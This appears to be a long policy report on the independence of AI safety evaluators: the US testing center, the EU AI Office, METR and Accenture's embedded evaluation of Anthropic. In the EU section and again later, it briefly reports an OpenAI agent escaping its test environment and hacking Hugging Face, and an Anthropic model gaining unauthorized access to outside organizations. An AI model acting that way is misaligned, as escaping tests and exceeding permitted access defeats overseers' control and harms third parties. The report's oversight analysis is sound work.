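Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26 asking them to allow publication "to the extent possible". His argument was mostly about competition with China. He said the center's research helped AI companies and research organizations outside government, and praised its reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work alongside the center. Publishing only the evaluations of Chinese models would satisfy part of his argument but leave the public without the center's findings on American models.

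The pause in publishing wasn't complete. On July 17 the center released another evaluation of a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, although the Associated Press later wrote that the center had stopped publishing its research. The evaluation was partly favorable, as NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to some attacks than other Chinese models it had evaluated.

There are good reasons to treat American and Chinese models differently. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so a public report reveals little that an attacker couldn't find out alone. Tests of an unreleased American model may involve trade secrets or reveal a weakness that the company hasn't fixed. But a government trying to protect its own industry would also publish the results for foreign models and withhold those for domestic ones.

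We could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the American center publishes a general summary once an American model is on sale and its developer has fixed any urgent flaws. The security reasons for withholding one are much weaker by then. The British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, so prompt publication is possible in at least some cases. If the American center publishes nothing about any American model long after release, protecting companies or avoiding embarrassment becomes a more likely motive.

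The stated reason for the pause may also be weakening. CBS News reported that the administration finalized its voluntary testing framework in August, but in November the Associated Press still described publication as stopped. Parts of the executive order may remain unfinished, however. The government could settle the question by saying which reports the pause covers and when it will end.

The Trump administration has kept its AI testing framework from the public. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those documents, outsiders can't tell what the companies agreed to or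 what role the center plays.

The center can still publish work that doesn't judge a particular American company. Its October guidance covers what developers should do when an AI agent acts outside its instructions, and its November draft covers how to measure the extra help AI gives people with a task. Both may be valuable, but guidance on testing is no substitute for test results that would let people compare the safety of different models.

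### Influence in the White House

In the autumn, the White House drew the center closer by planning to move three senior officials, a plan Reuters relayed, and by asking officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press learned of the request from two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement is hard for Congress or the courts to examine because it may leave no written instructions or clear record of who decided what.

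Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. A company can't directly threaten the center's appropriation, but its executives may have access to people who can tell the center what to test or withhold.

Center officials who hope to move to the White House could also face an incentive like that of SEC lawyers who hope to join a law firm. They may avoid findings that their future boss won't like, and the White House has an interest in almost everything the center finds. This is a reason to watch for bias, but it isn't evidence that bias has occurred.

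Others argue that moving closer to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Prominence matters because even an accurate report does little good if nobody with authority reads it, and events in mid-2026 suggest the center lacked it. Transformer reports that the center was only peripherally involved when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the Anthropic model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

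Better access might have helped, but the center also lacked influence because it is small and has no legal power over developers. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for these models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American center. The center may have found less, or it may have shared its findings only with the government. In either case, bringing a few officials into the White House would not give the center more testers.

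The argument that moving to the White House would bring the center more money is weaker. The president requested $27 million before the reported move, so the administration was willing to support a larger budget while the center still answered only to Commerce. Congress decides how much of any request to grant, and some members may hesitate to fund an evaluator they think the White House controls.

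The center can have both influence and independence in some of its work. Its director could brief the president first and still have the right to publish the findings afterwards. The White House could then openly reject the center's advice. The center's independence is at risk when the same officials use its findings, control the careers of the people who produce them, and decide whether anyone else may see them.

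### What a law could protect

The Commerce Department created the center, renamed it and changed its leaders without new legislation, and a later administration could close it. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the center a basis in law. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026.

The bill's $20 million a year reflects political limits as well as the center's needs. According to FedScoop, Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly how much the center would need. Transformer's sources said a House rule capped the amount at $20 million.

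The bill also calls for a study of whether the center should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists largely to promote economic growth. A move could reduce the conflict between promoting American AI companies and testing them, but each of those departments has its own interests in AI. The Department of War, for example, buys AI systems and was in dispute with Anthropic. A separate agency within Commerce might have more freedom, but its leaders would still answer to the president.

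A more ambitious draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST and have it license private evaluators. In July they had not yet introduced it, and it had lost most Democratic support because it would override state AI laws.

Writing the center's current duties into law would make it harder to abolish, and the stability might help it recruit. Such a law might not have saved Burns's job or prevented the halt in publication, since a president can still replace the director of an agency established by law and tell it to keep its results secret. A stronger law would require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time after a model's release. Officials who withheld part of a summary for security reasons would have to give the full version and their reasons to the relevant committees of Congress.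 The law could also give the director a fixed term and require written reasons for early removal.

Congress could still cut the budget of a center with all these protections. Funding for several years at a time would make cuts harder after a single unpopular report. It would also help the center hire people for projects that last longer than one budget. The center can hardly promise such work now, with $10 million a year and a loan that covered only two years.

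## The European AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union. It tests advanced AI models, as the British and American institutes do, but it can also enforce the EU's AI Act against the companies that make them. If evaluators depend on companies' goodwill because they lack legal access to models, the AI Office should depend on it less than the other institutes do.

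### Powers in force

Since August 2025 the AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose AI models, with the strictest duties applying to the most capable models. According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies must tell the Commission about these models, then assess and reduce the models' risk of causing large-scale harm. Most do so by following a voluntary code of practice. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code but Meta has not.

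The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, which a spokesman said in September was for "extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

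According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, informal "technical compliance dialogues" remain the AI Office's "first tool of choice", and the office may use its formal powers when these dialogues are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

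In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

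These requests were for information, not for access to a model, and the law's scope is unclear. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't cover models still in testing, the office may need companies' permission, much as the British institute does, to examine them at the stage when a bad result can most affect their release.

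The office's powers also don't protect it from political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. The Commission has to weigh threats like this when it decides whether to penalize an American developer. The Commission also wants Europe to develop and adopt more AI, and the AI Office works towards that goal as well as enforcing the Act. Publishing the technical findings separately from the decision on penalties would make it easier to see whether politics had affected the findings.

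### Money, pay and contracts

Like the British and American bodies, the AI Office is publicly funded, through the EU budget. It started with €46.5 million that the Commission moved from existing budgets, less than half of the British institute's initial £100 million, according to CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. New posts depend on the EU's yearly budget negotiations. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the 2027 budget.

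A Commission official told Soares in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Other counts of the people who evaluate models range from 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) to "over 40" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The second figure comes from Virkkunen, who said that most of these staff had technical backgrounds. Even the highest count is less than half the number of technical staff at the British institute.

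The compliance and safety teams have 72 people between them and would have 110 if they got all 38 new posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued for at least 200 in the two teams.

The office would struggle to recruit staff even with more money. Jobs it advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000 with little tax, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and rigid pay scales left little room to offer more. Staff must be EU citizens, and the office faces informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two staff moved to the British institute in 2025. Applications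 to be the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026.

Many of the new jobs will also be temporary. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 enforcement posts for 2027 on one-year contracts, extendable to six years in total. Anyone who takes one knows she will probably need another employer afterward. Like SEC lawyers, she might work harder to impress future employers or go easier on them. The yearly renewals also give her managers some power over her if she reaches a conclusion they dislike. The advertisement mentions that conflict-of-interest rules apply but gives no details.

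The Commission can also borrow experts from national governments, which normally keep paying their salaries. These secondments bring in expertise without relying on industry. But an expert from a country with its own leading AI company, such as France with Mistral, might hesitate to judge that company harshly before returning home.

### The scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts supports the office's staff. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on June 1, 2026, for renewable two-year terms. It had to choose one to three people from each country in the European Economic Area that had a suitable applicant. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from the area. Most members work at universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

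*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets the independence rules for members of the scientific panel. During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare any interest that could reasonably look like a conflict, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules.

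An earlier draft would have excluded anyone with any conflict of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued, however, that the best experts often have some contact with industry, such as research grants or contracts to attack a model's safeguards, and that this is acceptable if enough other members have none.

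The final rule defines independence by current jobs and contracts. It doesn't expressly require members to sell their shares in a developer, as Ian Hogarth did in Britain with his Anthropic stake. Nor does it expressly bar them from having recently worked for a developer or joining one when their terms end. The Commission can keep a member off a particular task if it sees a conflict, and publication lets outsiders judge for themselves.

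The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the most capable group. At least 31 of the 60 members must support it. Once the office has all the information it needs, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can then demand documents, test the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. An alert can also lead the Commission to classify the model as posing a systemic risk, which subjects it to the stricter duties. The office may instead close the alert without giving reasons, although the regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information.

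Alerts let the panel's experts raise a danger that officials might prefer to ignore. The rules protect the panel better from developers than from the Commission. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on an alert without being asked. But the Commission chooses the members, decides whether to reappoint them, and helps run the panel's secretariat. It pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they are not paid for alerts they start themselves. The panel can get documents from a company only if a third of its members back the request and the office agrees to it.

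The Commission's list of panel members, last updated in November 2026, still includes Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. If the list is current, he could vote on whether to send an alert to the office he advises. He could easily abstain, but a rule requiring him to do so would be clearer.

### Evaluations by contractors

The AI Office also pays outside organizations to help with evaluations. In 2025 it offered six contracts worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five cover particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and wider harm to society. The sixth covers software for testing AI agents.

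The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, asks contractors to work out how each kind of harm could happen and to propose risk thresholds, so they help decide what counts as dangerous as well as measuring it. They must also build tests that stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them. The office can order more complex work as needed, such as attacks on a model's safeguards.

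A group led by the nonprofit FAR.AI won the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026). The group has three main partners and three subcontractors. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding* reports a budget of €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year for six organizations. That would pay for about two full-time specialists at the $350,000 each that IFP estimates for the American center. Work for other clients could easily matter more to these organizations than the EU contract.

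METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has a contract to help the AI Office assess that risk. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses free access to their models and has worked with several of them on risk assessments. A developer that disliked METR's advice to the AI Office couldn't lawfully ignore the office, but it could stop cooperating with METR's other research. There is no evidence that the risk of losing this cooperation has influenced METR's advice.

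Contractors can also have reasons to be strict. SaferAI, a partner in the FAR.AI group, was among the organizations behind a public letter that urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Even if SaferAI is right, a developer could reasonably object if a group that campaigns for enforcement also helped to set the thresholds for enforcement.

Few independent evaluators are qualified for this work, according to Lawfare, so governments also share some contractors. SecureBio, another partner in the FAR.AI group, already had a contract with the American center for similar evaluations, according to SecureBio (2026). Agreement between European and American tests would be less reassuring if the same people designed both, since they could have missed the same danger in both.

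### The dispute over the code of practice

The office had already faced complaints about contractors while preparing the code of practice. The Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code and hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to help. Euronews (2025) reported that in June 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, alleging that the contractors had conflicts of interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the groups had first raised the issue in April and said the Commission had not responded.

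A consultancy that also works for AI companies might prefer rules those companies like. It could favor the companies when organizing meetings or summarizing comments, even if it writes none of the code. But a conflict of interest doesn't show that the contractors changed the text. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory also accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission directly to weaken the code. If they did, replacing the consultants would have left much of the industry's influence in place.

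Some of the people who helped with the code now help test compliance with the law. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that supported the AI Office in preparing the code, later won the contract on wider harm to society. It knows the rules well but may be slow to notice a risk that the code overlooks.

### What legal access changes

Before August 2026, the EU depended on voluntary offers from companies, such as Anthropic's offer to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Developers can now be fined for unlawfully refusing the AI Office's requests, so they have less power to punish the office for an unwelcome finding. The office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that the change already matters, since the office could insist on more than the companies had volunteered.

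A legal right to information helps the AI Office only if it knows what to ask for. The FAA did not know what to ask for when it reviewed the 737 MAX. The AI Office has a few dozen people to supervise every major developer. Contractors can provide some of the missing expertise, but many of the best-qualified ones want to stay on good terms with the companies they help to assess.

Contracting out tests therefore brings back some of the dependence that the law removed. The office could reduce this dependence by using its own right of access to get models for contractors and by paying for their use of the models, so that they don't need favors from the developer for that work. It could also require contractors to disclose their other dealings with the developer and have its own staff repeat some of their tests. Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would be simpler, but it might leave nobody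 qualified to do the tests.

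## Evaluators funded by donors or by AI companies

Private organizations now do much of the outside testing of frontier models. METR, the nonprofit that advises the European AI Office, relies mostly on donations and takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic pays Accenture, a large consultancy, to evaluate its models. In autumn 2026, Anthropic announced plans for both organizations to work inside the company as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders with nearly the same access as employees.

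### METR's money

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and split off in late 2023. METR says its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. It also lists the British AI Security Institute, so one evaluator helps to fund another. METR can't accept donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. When it assesses a company, its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its report.

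The donations have grown quickly. METR (2025) said in November 2025 that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. That is seven times what Congress gives the American center each year, although METR may spend the money over several years.

METR's long list of donors gives it some protection, because it could survive losing one of them. But the list doesn't show how much each donor gave, so readers can't tell whether METR relies heavily on a few.

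### Free models and access

METR does accept in-kind support from AI developers, who give it what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure, and normally charge for, the use of their models. METR uses the free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Free tokens make METR somewhat dependent on AI developers, but it could probably replace them. If METR used $3 million worth a year and a developer that provided a third of them cut it off after a harsh report, it would have to find another $1 million a year. An organization that had just raised $71 million could afford that.

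Developers don't sell access to unreleased models, internal records or the people who built the models, so money can't replace it. METR needs this access for much of its work, and its donors presumably support it partly because it can see what other nonprofits can't. A developer that shut METR out could therefore hurt its fundraising, even if the developer had never paid it anything. The British institute faces the same pressure over access, but its public budget is less likely to shrink if a company stops cooperating.

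METR also has some protection if a company refuses to work with it. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one of them would not end its work. A developer that dropped METR soon after a critical report would also appear to be hiding something.

METR seems to have kept its access to Anthropic after at least one critical report. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Three months later, METR staff began an eleven-week assessment at the company.

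METR also handled Anthropic's response to the criticism openly. It wrote an updated review to account for changes the company planned, then published the original and the update together. METR (2026) says both documents include an appendix that describes the review process and the differences between the versions. Publishing the original lets readers see whether METR softened its view after talking to the company.

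This is good evidence that METR will criticize a company it depends on, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a finding that could delay an important release. A company that wants credit for openness can tolerate criticism of its reasoning more easily than losing a quarter's sales.

### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Some critics doubt METR's independence because of its donors' ties to Anthropic. The best-known example is a grant of about $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, before METR split off from the center. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

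That grant is weak evidence about METR today. The Alignment Research Center also did theoretical research, so the evaluation team may have received only part of the money. METR's current list of supporters, which is incomplete, doesn't include Open Philanthropy under either that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving.

Another, more recent tie involves the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which METR thanks for recommending it to donors. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. An investor can lose money if an evaluator's report damages the company. But people usually fund research on losing control of AI because the danger worries them. They may want harsh reports more than higher share prices, so we can't infer their wishes from their investments alone.

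METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees deals with the most direct conflict of interest. The wording on its website doesn't mention investors or former employees who still own shares. An employee's money could perhaps also reach METR through a pooled fund that supports it, as long as the employee did not direct the grant. METR could address much of this by publishing the size of each large donation and asking large donors to declare their holdings in AI companies.

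Critics also argue that people who fund AI safety work, people who do it and people at Anthropic might agree about which questions deserve money without anyone applying pressure. They often know one another and share advisers, and many of the funders would gain if Anthropic did well. The usual reply is that governments and foundations outside this circle have started to fund the field. METR's own list, for example, includes Pew, Packard and the British government.

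If these ties affected METR's judgement, we would expect it to judge Anthropic more leniently than OpenAI or Google. Its published work doesn't allow a good comparison, because most of the company risk reports it has reviewed are Anthropic's. A fairer test would be to give the same private report to METR and to an evaluator with different donors, and have both write down their conclusions before talking to each other.

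### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, 2026. Faculty, an AI firm that Accenture owns, leads the work. Faculty will test models and their safeguards, including by simulating attacks, and assess whether models behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and talk to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

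Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes both sums as commitments, but Anthropic wrote "expect to invest". The announcement says the money is for building capacity, which could include Anthropic's own staff and computers, so Anthropic's $1 billion is not necessarily a fee to Accenture.

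Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work directly, but admits that such work shouldn't be funded this way in the long run. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company would prefer a pooled fund or government money, and says it is paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet. That description is fair, but Anthropic could still have reduced the conflict of interest, for example by paying several years' fees in advance to a third party that would decide whether to renew the contract.

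Accenture also earns money from Anthropic's products. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help large organizations adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). A report that Claude was unsafe could make Accenture's customers hesitate to adopt it. This conflict of interest would remain even if somebody else paid for the evaluations.

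Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025), so it is less likely to favor Anthropic over its main rival. But having both partnerships gives Accenture a stake in the success of frontier AI generally, so the more plausible bias is leniency towards problems that all the leading models share.

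Accenture's size protects it from dependence on a single client better than most auditors are protected. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of the total. However, the people who write the reports work in or with Faculty, a much smaller business that could depend heavily on the contract.

Accenture also has an interest in winning future clients. Its shares rose 7% in after-hours trading when the companies announced the deal, which suggests that investors expect evaluation to become a substantial business. Other developers will watch how Accenture treats Anthropic before they decide whether to hire it. They may want an evaluator whose approval persuades the public, in which case strict evaluations would help Accenture attract them, or they may want a lenient one. Companies that pay their own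 auditors have often wanted leniency.

Anthropic says that Accenture understands how businesses and governments use AI, which should help it find problems that tests of a model in isolation miss. The firm can also hire and train evaluators faster than a nonprofit can. A government that wanted every frontier developer to have a resident team of evaluators would probably need firms like Accenture.

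### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

In September Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators could see or how they should report their findings. It partly addressed this on October 15, when it announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, a place to work, and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

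The terms exclude a few kinds of information, including customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says that architectural details could do serious damage if they leaked to the other companies METR works with, and that they seldom matter to a risk assessment. Staff can get approval to share them when they do matter. This seems a reasonable precaution, but Anthropic decides whether a detail is relevant before the evaluators have seen it.

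Anthropic allows different evaluators different rights:

- For a narrow study, Anthropic chooses what information to provide and must approve publication.
- Evaluators with intermediate access see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can remove information that falls into agreed categories, and they can say whether they think the removals were justified.
- METR's embedded team has the fullest access and similar publication rights.

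Anthropic still makes the final decision about which information belongs in a protected category. METR can then say publicly what access it had. If Anthropic used the categories to hide something embarrassing, readers would probably find out only if METR complained.

The team works under an enforceable contract, and METR must keep the rest of its staff, including researchers who have other projects with Anthropic, away from the team's work. This protects confidential information and may stop other collaborations from influencing the assessment. But it also means that most of METR's experts can't check the team's evidence, so the assessment depends heavily on the judgement of six people who see Anthropic's staff every day.

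Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. Both can see problems that outsiders would miss. But bank examiners represent an agency with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR can only publish its concerns and rely on others to act on them.

Other evaluators had narrower rights than METR in October. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report. For an earlier review, it had received the unedited report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic had answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could redact that review or refuse to let SecureBio publish it. The company said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the current work.

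Accenture's rights were also narrower than METR's at that stage, although Anthropic's September announcement had said that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. Accenture may get full access as the partnership develops, but for now Anthropic gives less freedom to Accenture, which it pays, than to METR, which it does not pay.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that independent evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement. Whether it meets the operational one depends on how much work it could do without free models and access. Accenture as a whole could survive without Anthropic's money, but its commercial ties make it hard to call the arrangement independent by Anthropic's standard.

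Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other nonprofits would pay for some embedded evaluation themselves. It is also talking to possible new evaluators such as Hugging Face. Hugging Face hosts some models that compete with Anthropic's, so it might have a reason to judge Anthropic harshly and a commercial use for what it learned.

### OpenAI and the White House Accord

OpenAI made a similar promise in September 2026. 春夏冬 reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's plan by saying OpenAI would do the same. According to Kalkar and colleagues, both companies committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges and giving them access to models before release.

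METR had already worked with OpenAI on narrower projects. In August it published an investigation of an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face. In October it published the results of a three-week project in which one METR employee and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Visits like this let evaluators examine one system closely. A resident team is more likely to notice a problem nobody anticipated, but its members also have more time to befriend the people they assess.

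The largest developers made a broader commitment at the White House on September 29, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators".

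The Accord has no legal force. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning it into law later. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarizes the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If they keep to this timetable, they will choose their auditors before they finish the standards the auditors are likely to use. The auditors may have little to measure the companies against at first, and may even help write the rules they later apply.

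"Auditors or evaluators" could mean a nonprofit that works unpaid, such as METR, or a commercial firm, such as Accenture. A pledge to hire auditors makes the commercial model more likely, and METR's staff could hardly work inside all six companies. The Accord may therefore spread the commercial model, which Anthropic regards as temporary.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the Accord contains a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance services, so it would probably gain from rules about who may do this work. Her question is still good because voluntary AI audits have no equivalent of the board that oversees American financial auditors.

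### Who decides what the public sees

An evaluator can investigate thoroughly and still have little influence if the company controls what it publishes. Kalkar and colleagues think that tensions over publication already threaten the independence of embedded evaluators. The terms have varied a lot between projects:

- METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. The summary calls this a departure from METR's usual practice.
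- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a joint report on risks from AI agents. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public one, as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains.
- Anthropic could block or redact a review of its August risk report that METR published on October 20. METR said that Anthropic removed nothing and that their discussions did not change its conclusions. It had agreed to this work before Anthropic announced its new terms.

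A company with a veto may choose not to use it, as happened with the October review. But readers see only the reviews that such a company allows. Even if every published review says that nobody removed anything, the company could have blocked an unfavorable one. Giving evaluators the right to publish without approval solves this problem in a way that a promise to use the veto sparingly doesn't.

The most serious test so far was a study of how quickly Anthropic's research is speeding up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on performance, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free tokens, most of which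 METR used to analyze the data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR was free to publish these conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than in its October terms, which covered only agreed categories. METR could reveal that Anthropic had used this right and say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

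Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to keep some things secret, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast. But almost any detailed evidence about how a company speeds up its research could also help a competitor do so. The same reason could therefore justify removing both dangerous and awkward information, and readers can't tell which kind Anthropic removed.

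The missing evidence matters more than it would for a simple measurement because it had several plausible interpretations. METR and Anthropic researchers were both very uncertain about what it meant. Another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same data, but outsiders have to accept or reject METR's judgement largely on trust.

The access still gave the public something valuable. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The unpublished version of its report sounded less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"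 would have been more informative.

In a companion review of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that had seen only the public report would have had much less basis for either judgment.

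Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just their verdicts. She thinks companies need to know how their competitors manage risks in enough detail to copy what works, and outside scientists need the evidence to take part in debates about safety standards. Publishing evidence also lets others judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing "overly-friendly" ones.

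Cotra accepts that evaluators sometimes have to leave out trade secrets. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out six weeks after her essay, shows how much that exception can cover. A third party could read the full report and confirm that each deletion fits an agreed category. The British AI Security Institute could do this, since it already handles confidential information from developers. But it also funds METR, so a panel with members from several countries might be more convincing.

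### METR and Accenture compared

METR and Accenture differ most in who pays them. Anthropic selected both, and it can stop working with either.
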